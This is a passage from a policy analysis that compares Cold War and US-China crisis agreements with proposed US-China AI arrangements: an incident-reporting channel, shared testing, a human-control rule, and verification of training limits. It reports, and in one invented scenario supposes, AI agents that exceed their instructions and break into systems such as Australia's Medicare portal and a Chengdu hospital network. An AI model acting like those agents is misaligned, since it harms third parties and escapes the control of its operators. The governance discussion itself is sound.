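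The 1986 seismic project is easier to assess because its participants set up monitoring on the ground, which their governments had failed to do. Official talks about checking limits on underground tests had stalled. In *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, a paper opposing a congressional call for test ban talks, Hackett blamed Moscow for refusing to discuss better verification. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Within two months American seismologists were recording earth tremors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

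For nearly 30 years American officials had doubted that Moscow would accept foreign monitors near its test sites, and a private organisation had now sent some there. The scientists also measured how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which helps in estimating the size of an explosion. But the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments when Soviet testing resumed in 1987. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's nuclear explosions in an official joint experiment, and in 1990 they agreed on new verification rules for two treaties from the 1970s.

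Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for a test ban made the project possible, and he could have ended it at any time. The project probably sped up an opening he already wanted. A similar AI project might let American and Chinese researchers run the same safety tests on an open-weight model and compare the results. This would reveal no company's secrets and would show the two governments whether their experts could agree on what a test measures.

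### What so few cases can prove

Historians can't rerun a negotiation with different participants to see whether the outcome changes. They also know most about treaties that governments completed, so they can easily overlook talks that failed early, with or without outside help. Comparing the chemical and biological treaties doesn't isolate the effect of who took part, because the industry's attitude, the science and the American president also differed. When a leader welcomed wider participation, as Reagan did when he endorsed the senators' observer group, that may be a sign he already wanted a treaty.

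Detailed evidence from individual cases is more reliable than a count of successes. For the submarine missiles and the earthquake estimates, historians know what the mistake was, who could have corrected it and why those people had no chance to. Both cases support giving independent specialists access to the data and the draft text. The evidence that public pressure produces stronger agreements is weaker. It comes largely from the test ban, and even there campaigners got an end to fallout while the nuclear powers continued to develop their weapons.

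AI talks also differ from all these negotiations in ways that could matter. Parents in St Louis could measure fallout with a child's tooth, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the company lets them. Private companies own most frontier models and would have to carry out many of the limits, while the missiles discussed at SALT belonged to the governments negotiating over them. None of these cases shows what happens when the companies that build a technology are also the main source of evidence about its dangers.

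## Which past agreements resemble the ones proposed for AI?

The agreements most like the incident channel and the human-control pledge helped rival governments communicate or set rules for how their forces behave near each other. The United States and the Soviet Union made several during the Cold War, and those that officials used routinely have the best records. The United States and China have similar agreements, but Beijing has often cut off contact during crises. The closest precedent for software is the two countries' 2015 understanding on commercial hacking. Intrusions fell around that time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

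SALT and the test ban limited weapons or their testing. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the Dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures because they have no means of verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power between the two countries. The joint guardrails would need a different comparison if they ever limited what companies may build.

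### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes waited hours for each other's messages. Eight months later their governments agreed to set up a direct link. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the link connected teleprinters, not red telephones, in the Pentagon and the Kremlin by cable, with a radio circuit as a back-up. The two governments chose written messages because these gave leaders time to read and think, while telephone calls would have relied on rapid translation.

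The 1963 US-Soviet hotline agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), is short but has a detailed annex. Each government had to keep its end of the line working and deliver messages promptly to its own leader. The annex specified how many teleprinters each side would give the other, who would supply the coding equipment and which language each would write in. Operators sent the first test message 71 days after the signing and then tested the line every day. More than seven weeks after the September summit, the AI incident channel was still not working. That isn't unusually slow, but neither government has published anything like the 1963 annex.

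Sources disagree about when the hotline was first used. The Arms Control Association says the United States used it when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963. The official American history, in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, says the first substantive message came from the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, on 5 June 1967, as the Six Day War began. Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson had exchanged 20 messages by the end of the war.

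On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack and explain that American aircraft were heading to the scene, a movement Soviet commanders might otherwise have misread. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, considered this a very successful use of the hotline, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

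Thompson was not a neutral judge. Simon and Simon noted in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* that Johnson and Kosygin had both praised the line, but that no scholar had tested whether it deserved the praise. Neither government has published a full list of the hotline's uses, so nobody can work out how often it helped. The *Liberty* message does show that a hotline can help when the sender wants to reassure and the recipient is willing to listen.

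### Reporting accidents

The 1963 agreement gave leaders a way to communicate but did not specify what they had to report. The two governments began to set such requirements in 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war, and to do all it could to make the weapon harmless. Each also promised to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war, and to give notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other country.

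The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is the nearest Cold War equivalent of the proposed channel for reporting AI incidents, because it covers a government's own systems going wrong. Its effect is hard to measure, since no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident and each government could decide for itself whether an event was dangerous enough to report. In November 1979, a training scenario in an American warning computer made it show a large Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported the false alarm, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter. It is debatable whether the agreement required Washington to report a fault in its own computers. An agreement on AI incidents would have to be clearer about this, since most of the incidents it covered would be faults in a government's own systems.

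In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The American centre is part of the State Department, and the Soviet Union put its centre in the defence ministry. The hotline was reserved for leaders, while duty officers at the centres exchanged standard notices day and night, such as notices of planned missile tests. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged about 25,000 notices before Russia stopped sending most of them in 2023.

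Officers who handle these notices every day know where to send an urgent one. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. OpenAI's warning to Australia in September 2026 failed in much the same way because it went to an inbox for public tip-offs.

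In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for questions about cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Russia denied involvement, and the warning had no obvious effect. A notification line can clear up misunderstandings, but it does little about the other government's deliberate acts.

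### Rules for navies

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships often cut across each other's bows or aimed guns at each other, and pilots flew low over the other side's decks. An American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The naval staffs then needed only two sessions of nine days each to reach an agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussions held away from political attention.

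The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 requires captains to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks. They use signals, such as flags and lights, to announce manoeuvres that might surprise the other crew. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and the two navies meet every year to review them. The first review led to a 1973 protocol that banned mock attacks on civilian ships.

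The annual reviews changed how crews behaved. John Lehman, US Navy secretary for much of the 1980s, recalled that some Soviet practices stopped after one of these meetings. The Americans also changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers because Soviet officers had complained, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022).

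The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents became much rarer in the agreement's first ten years. One commonly cited estimate is that they fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1982–83. However, the navies decided what to count, and relations between the two governments had also improved in the early 1970s, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the agreement. Nor did it prevent bad behaviour in a serious crisis. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, its navy tried to interfere with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage.

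The annual meetings continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The 2020 meeting did not take place, which the U.S. Navy blamed on the pandemic, not politics. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put the agreement under much greater strain, although the Naval Historical Foundation argues that the negotiators designed it for such times.

Engineers from the United States and China could review AI incidents in the same way and adjust the reporting rules each time. But each navy owned its ships, could see what the other's ships were doing and had its own sailors to protect. AI companies would describe their failures to competitors and often be the only ones who knew what had happened.

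### When Beijing doesn't answer

China and the United States opened a hotline between their leaders in June 1998 and one between their defence ministries ten years later. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said the bombing was a mistake. Despite the leaders' hotline, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for about a week.

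The US and Chinese armed forces signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It provides for regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air, but it lacks the detailed rules of conduct found in the Soviet-American agreement of 1972. The two countries added voluntary rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015.

The consultation agreement made little difference when, three years after it was signed, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island without permission. American officials struggled for hours to find anyone in Beijing who would discuss the collision, and American diplomats did not see the crew until 3 April. China released the crew after 11 days, after the United States sent a letter saying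 it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed North America. The US said the balloon was for spying, while China said it was for weather research. The same day, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing refused.

Beijing suspended a US-China hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises South China Morning Post reporting. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore the hotline, but they have made limited use of it. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that maritime meetings between the two countries also stopped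 in August 2022 and did not resume until April 2024.

### Why does China refuse?

Beijing said it refused Austin's call because the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. It also objects more generally to American patrols near its coast. After maritime talks in May 2026, the Chinese side said it opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). In Beijing's view, the best way to prevent a collision is for American aircraft to stay away, and rules that make their flights safer may only encourage them to keep coming.

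Outside analysts suggest other reasons. Suspending talks is an easy way to punish Washington, and American commanders may be more careful if they aren't sure anyone will pick up the telephone. Chinese officers also can't say much until the Party leadership has decided on a position. Punishment best explains the 2022 suspensions, since Beijing announced them as a response to Pelosi's visit. Slow decision-making is at least as plausible for 2001, when local commanders may have misled Beijing about the collision.

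Suspicion of American motives also affected the AI talks. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

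Military contacts improved in 2026. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) shows that neither delegation's leader was close to ministerial rank. Later that month, while Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, officers in Shanghai reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) says they also discussed topics for 2027.

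The US can also hold up an agreement. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of another South China Morning Post report, says that China proposed the planned memorandum on crisis communication and was keen to sign it, but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. Experts cited in the report thought existing arrangements suited accidental collisions but not a major crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

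In the first hours of a serious AI incident, as after the 2001 collision, the facts would probably be unclear and leaders would want time to think. The incident channel could allow for this by letting a government acknowledge a warning before it explains anything. A duty officer in Beijing could confirm within an hour that a warning had arrived, without consulting the leadership or accepting any blame. This would require much less of China than a call between ministers, and Washington would at least know that someone had read the message.

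### The 2015 understanding on hacking

In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into American companies to steal trade secrets. By the summer of 2015, Washington was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. That September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" (SC Media, *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*). The pledge covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, so the two governments could still spy on each other. They also promised to respond to each other's requests for help with investigations, hold senior-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline for disputes about those requests.

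The understanding resembled the AI commitments of 2026 in that it was a political promise announced at a summit, it dealt with software that governments can't easily see, and many of the people affected worked for private companies. It also had no inspectors, so most of the public evidence about compliance came from FireEye, an American cybersecurity company.

FireEye studied 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for the Chinese state. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. These monthly figures probably include older intrusions that were still active, because 262 is a small total for nearly three and a half years.

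If the figures are right, the monthly number had already fallen by more than 30 by July 2015, two months before the two presidents made their promise. It fell by at least 36 more by the following May, though some of that drop may also have come before the promise. The promise can't explain the earlier fall, which FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* dates from mid-2014. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, some Obama administration officials credited a combination of indictments, sanctions and diplomacy. The timing fits, since the decline began soon after the charges against the five officers. But Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to earn money on the side by working for companies.

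Chinese hacking may have fallen less than it appeared to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* suggests that Chinese hackers may have become harder to detect or moved to other targets. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had almost tripled in the first seven months of 2016. A critic told The Christian Science Monitor that FireEye's sample was too small to show a rise or decline, though the company disagreed. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* describes the true number of intrusions as virtually impossible to know.

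The American government was also cautious. In June 2016 a senior official told Fortune (2016) that the government was not ready to say China was fully complying. FireEye had found at least two American companies that Chinese hackers had broken into that year. The hackers had installed "back doors" for later use, but FireEye had seen no sign that they had taken data. Such cases are difficult for a pledge against theft, because the victim can find the break-in before anyone has stolen anything.

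The understanding still had some influence. China made a similar deal with the United Kingdom a month later, and the G20 countries accepted the same principle in November 2015. But the improvement didn't last. American officials said in 2018 that China was violating its promise, and that December prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. China denied the accusations. The two countries had also begun a trade war that year, so Beijing had less to gain from good relations and less to fear from threatened sanctions.

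A similar dispute now concerns AI models. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's output. The agencies said the companies had probably done so with "Chinese government awareness", as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported, and China called the accusation groundless. Even if the accusation is true, Beijing could claim it had kept the 2015 promise, because knowing about the copying is different from supporting it. An AI agreement that relies on words like "knowingly" would also fail to cover anything a private company does without official help.

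The experience with FireEye, a private security company, is more encouraging. An analysis in Lawfare argues that investigators disagree much less about which country was behind an intrusion than about what the intruders wanted. Such companies could therefore help governments notice when someone breaks an AI agreement. They would be less useful for telling an accident from an attack, because that depends on intent.

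### Does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

Politicians and journalists often compare AI with nuclear weapons. The comparison works for some features of the technology and fails for others.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countability | Satellites can count missile silos and bombers | Anyone with a model's file can copy it, though data centres are easier to count | Only for hardware |
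| Private ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own most frontier models | No |
| Civilian use | Reactors use some of the same materials, but a warhead has no everyday use | The same model can help a doctor or a hacker | Partly |
| Speed of change | Weapons stay in service for decades | New models appear every few months | No |
| Detectability | Instruments abroad can detect explosions and large radiation leaks | Even the victim may not notice an intrusion | Poorly |
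| Attribution | Radar and satellites can usually trace a missile launch | An agent can act through other people's computers | Poorly |
| Harm from one's own system | An accident can hurt the owner and its neighbours | An accident can hurt the owner and its neighbours | Yes |

The incident channel differs from past agreements mainly because private companies own the AI systems. In 1967 Johnson could tell Kosygin where American aircraft were going because he commanded them, but a president may know nothing about a failed safety test at OpenAI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Either the company or its government could therefore delay a warning before it reached the other country.

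An AI attack is harder to trace to its source than a missile attack, but an accident with either could be misread. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that an AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country it attacked might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that leaders might have only minutes to decide if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network. A missile fired between the two countries takes about half an hour to arrive, so in the worst case an AI incident could leave leaders less time than the attack the hotline's designers feared.

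Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, but he warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. A hotline would then be of little use, and rules that both sides had already accepted would help more, as they did at sea. Sisson suggests one such rule, that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. It would go further than the 2024 Lima pledge, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

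AI changes quickly, which is a problem for any written rule about it. A list of reportable AI incidents might be out of date within a year. Captains can still follow signals from 1972 because ships have changed little in the ways that matter for avoiding collisions. Yearly reviews were frequent enough for the navies but would probably be too slow for AI.

The comparison with nuclear agreements works best for accidents that cross borders, where agreements on nuclear power are a better model than those on nuclear weapons. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government said nothing to other countries for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report a serious radioactive release to any state it might affect, either directly or through the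 International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

The Chernobyl convention protects third countries, but the published plans for the AI channel do not mention them. The convention also works partly because a large radiation leak is hard to hide. An AI accident may go unnoticed even by its victim, as the Medicare breach nearly did, so a government or company has less reason to report it promptly.

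Officials could practise using such a channel more easily for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear accidents that could start a war are so rare that the 1971 agreement gave officials hardly any practice, whereas minor AI incidents are common, as OpenAI's notices to organisations around the world show. The two governments could begin by exchanging reports on these low-stakes cases and learn which office in the other government responds.

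## How far could the talks go?

The United States and China could probably run a channel for reporting AI incidents without much trust, because it would restrict neither country and each government would decide what to send. A limit on training frontier models is much further away, because most of the tools for verifying one don't exist yet and the two countries would want different limits. Shared testing practice, joint action against misuse and a rule on military decisions fall between these two in difficulty.

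| Possible agreement | What the two sides must define | What they must share | How each could check the other | What each gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A reportable incident, a deadline and a contact | Time, systems affected, how to stop the harm | Compare notices with what victims and security companies find | Some embarrassment and technical detail |
| Shared testing practice | Which models and dangers to test | Test methods, perhaps later results | Run the same test on the same open-weight model | Little, unless a test reveals a dangerous method |
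| Joint action against misuse | Which groups and which capabilities | Warnings, suspects, traces of attacks | See whether the other side acts on requests | Intelligence sources, perhaps the freedom to release some models |
| Human-control rule | "Major" military action, and what the human must do | Doctrine, and records after an incident | Mostly indirectly | Speed in combat |
| Limits on training or deployment | A threshold and the models it covers | Chip stocks, data-centre sites, evidence of what the chips do | Inspections, monitoring devices, intelligence | Part of its lead (US) or a chance to catch up (China) |

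The table ranks the agreements from easiest to hardest, judged by how much each would require the two sides to give up and how easily one side could cheat. They may not be reached in that order, because a serious accident could make both governments accept something they had refused for years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, cites the Cuban missile crisis as a scare that led rivals to cooperate fairly quickly.

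### Why companies have to report first

Triolo noted that each government needs reports from its own AI companies before it can warn the other. Neither has a national system designed for AI accidents that cross borders.

The United States relies mainly on state law and voluntary promises. A California law in force since January 2026, SB 53, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that the law mostly applies only after someone has been harmed. If thieves copied a model's parameters, the developer would have to report the theft only once it had led to death, injury or property damage.

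The White House Accord of September 2026 deals with what happens inside the companies that signed it. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

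On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. They will also announce a timetable for controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement.

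Such controls could help a company notice a runaway agent within minutes instead of weeks. But the commitments announced in December don't include telling the government about one, so a company could fully comply with the accord and Washington could still have no information to send to Beijing.

China's rules require faster reporting, but they deal with networks that fail or come under attack in China. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. It is unclear whether these rules would make a Chinese company report that its own AI agent had damaged a computer system abroad. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but doesn't settle this question.

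### A hospital in Chengdu

Suppose that an American company is testing an agent that compares medical prices. The agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China, and its activity shuts down the laboratory and booking systems for 30 hours. The hospital postpones operations and loses the equivalent of $3 million, but nobody dies. This scenario is invented, though the agent behaves much like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

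The hospital's technicians would notice first, but they would see only an outage, which might look like an ordinary criminal attack. The company could find the cause in its logs, but might not know that the computers belonged to a hospital. Nobody can see both what the AI did and the harm it caused, which Gomez and colleagues regard as one of the conditions that justify an early warning.

The hospital would report to China's internet regulator within hours. The company's duty is less clear. It would probably have to tell California's emergency office if the agent had injured a patient, but a postponed operation may not count as an injury. If the company did report, the state office would still have to pass the news to whichever federal agency ran the channel. Washington could shorten this route by requiring companies to notify that agency directly.

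Whether the United States would have to tell China depends on the threshold. The table applies three possible thresholds described by Gomez and colleagues.

| Trigger | Where it comes from | Does the hospital case qualify? | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | SB 53's numerical threshold | No | Never |
| An outage of more than 24 hours and a loss above €100,000 | EU rules for financial companies, which also count customers and countries affected | Yes | After a day |
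| The developer has lost control of the system | The researchers' own framework | Yes | When the company notices |

A threshold based on control would give the earliest warning, while the hospital could still use it, but it would also produce more notices about events that turn out to be harmless. Gomez and colleagues deal with this by separating incidents that need joint action from those that only warrant an alert. They tried their framework on ten incidents and classified five as needing joint action, two as warranting only an alert and three as neither. Those three included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case of military targeting, so even criteria written to catch dangerous incidents can leave some out. A US-China channel that excluded military systems would also leave out some dangerous incidents.

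Someone then has to answer the message, and Triolo suggested to VOA that each government would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions. A duty officer in Beijing would first want to know whether the agent was still running, how to stop it and whether anyone had sent it on purpose. The Americans could reply with the internet addresses it had used and the time the company switched it off. Chinese investigators could check these against the hospital's records instead of taking the whole explanation on trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sisson thinks that if the agent had reached nuclear command systems instead of a hospital, the message should go quickly to both leaders.

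The company's model, its security measures and most of its test records could stay secret, as could the patients' files and any unrepaired software flaw. Triolo thinks the channel's survival during periods of tension would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

China has reason to worry about this. In July, Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, said that talks help Washington see where China is going with AI. She asked whether the United States wanted to lose its ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument for winning over sceptics in Washington, but Beijing can infer from it that anything China reports could become intelligence. Limiting the first notices to the time, the effect and the way to stop the harm would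 reduce that risk.

The case becomes much harder if someone downloads a Chinese open-weight model, runs it on a rented server in a third country and attacks a hospital in Ohio. The Chinese developer would have no logs and might learn of the attack from the news. A reporting rule couldn't make the developer disclose an attack it didn't know about, but Washington could still use the channel to ask Beijing for help.

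### Testing and misuse

The two governments could compare how they test AI models, because each already reviews some before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order giving the US government 30 days to examine certain frontier models. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Since 2023 China has required security assessments for many public AI services, and much of the assessment concerns what chatbots say about politics.

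Negotiators would therefore have to agree on which dangers to test for. Both governments would want to know whether a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, but American officials have no use for a test of loyalty to the Communist Party. Negotiators would also have to be careful about what they exchanged, because a thorough test of biological knowledge contains many of the difficult steps in making a weapon. They might share a test's format and scoring but not its questions.

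Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic early aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. A joint exercise would be more demanding. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, lists multinational exercises with AI scenarios as one measure of a country's ability to share information about risks. American and Chinese officials could rehearse the hospital case in an afternoon to test whether calls between them would be answered.

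Joint action against criminals and terrorists would require more of both governments. Bessent has said that future talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to The Express Tribune. The two governments could start with biological weapons, which neither wants terrorists to have. For example, they could both require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check suspicious orders, without limiting AI models.

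Cybercrime would be harder to agree on, because the two governments disagree about who the criminals are. Bessent said in November that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. American negotiators may therefore ask China to restrict its open-weight models, and Beijing would see this as a commercial demand presented as a safety measure. Each side would also have to reveal how it had traced an attacker, and could judge the other's sincerity only by how its requests were handled. Both governments have named misuse as a topic but have published no protocol.

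### A rule for military decisions

To turn the human-control pledge into a rule, the two countries would have to agree on which actions are "major" and what the human must do. They start from different positions. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. A weapon had to be lethal, free of human intervention throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations.

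A workable rule could require a named officer to approve any attack on the other country's territory or on a ship or aircraft with people aboard. The officer would need enough information to judge the target, and the authority to refuse. The rule would have to exempt some defences, such as the guns warships already carry that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would be too slow.

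A rule requiring human approval for attacks would be harder to check than a limit on missiles. A drone could wait for an officer's approval in peacetime and attack without it after a software update, and an inspector looking at it would see no difference. The two armed forces could publish their rules, explain them to each other at their existing meetings and keep records for use after an incident, but none of these measures would reveal a secret wartime setting.

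Each side would give up some speed and fear that the other hadn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that mistakes by military AI will repeatedly kill people until a catastrophic error forces a change. He may be too pessimistic, because a government that worries about its own machines starting a war has a reason to keep a person in charge even if it thinks the enemy is cheating.

### Limits on training or deployment

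A limit could cap the calculations used to train a model, restrict the number of chips in one place, or forbid the release of a model that fails a safety test. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule can be easy to verify and still miss the danger, because a model trained with less computing power than the limit allows might be more dangerous than a larger one, particularly as training methods improve. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and considers how governments might check restrictions on the research itself.

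The choice of limit also affects who benefits. If neither country could train a model more capable than today's best American one, American companies would have to stop advancing at once, while Chinese companies could continue until they caught up. If the agreement instead stopped both countries from adding chips, the United States would keep its larger stock and probably its lead. Washington would therefore prefer the limit on chips and Beijing the limit on capability, much as the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on multiple warheads that suited its own side.

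There has been almost no progress on such limits. Vladimir Putin, who joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, said the three leaders broadly agreed on monitoring some uses of AI to prevent security threats, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The agreement he described does not commit any of them to a limit.

### How could anyone check a training limit?

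Inspectors would have to check whether known data centres were being used as their owners declared, and whether anyone had hidden others. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so inspectors would have something physical to look for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how they could count the chips in a data centre and check each one's unique identifier against a list.

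They could also compare the electricity a site should need with what it uses. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips, and each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. The site should draw about 14 megawatts. If it draws 20, the extra power could run about 4,300 undeclared chips. Inefficient cooling or other equipment might also explain the difference, so it would be a reason to inspect the building but wouldn't prove cheating.

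Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to find out, each of which should ideally work on its own.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its own activity | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers the other side doesn't trust |
| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
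| Outside sensors | Meters estimate the total computing done, and a trusted computer repeats part of the declared work | Nobody has solved all the technical problems, and a company might fake the data |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People can lie |
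| Intelligence | Each government spies on the other's programme | Hard to prove to anyone else |

The least familiar idea is to repeat part of the training run. A company would keep a sealed record of the run, and inspectors would pick a section at random, repeat the calculation on a computer both sides trusted, and compare the results. A company that had secretly trained a different model would struggle to produce a matching record. The inspectors would need access to data and code worth billions of dollars, so the check would have to prevent them from copying it.

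*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines several of these tools. Inspectors would visit data centres and install tamper-proof cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also suggests slowing the connections between chips, because large training runs need fast connections and answering users' questions generally doesn't.

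Slower connections may be less useful than before. Much of the work of improving a model now happens after its initial training, when the model produces many answers and learns from the best ones. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that this later stage would use about 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. Producing those answers looks much like serving customers, so inspectors could struggle to tell the two apart.

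China may also distrust hardware checks built by an American company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) draws on a December 2025 report that Nvidia was building technology to check where its chips are. American officials might welcome this as a way to catch smugglers, but Beijing is more likely to see it as a tracking device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation. China would find the draft treaty's remote switch-off even harder to accept if an American company supplied the switch.

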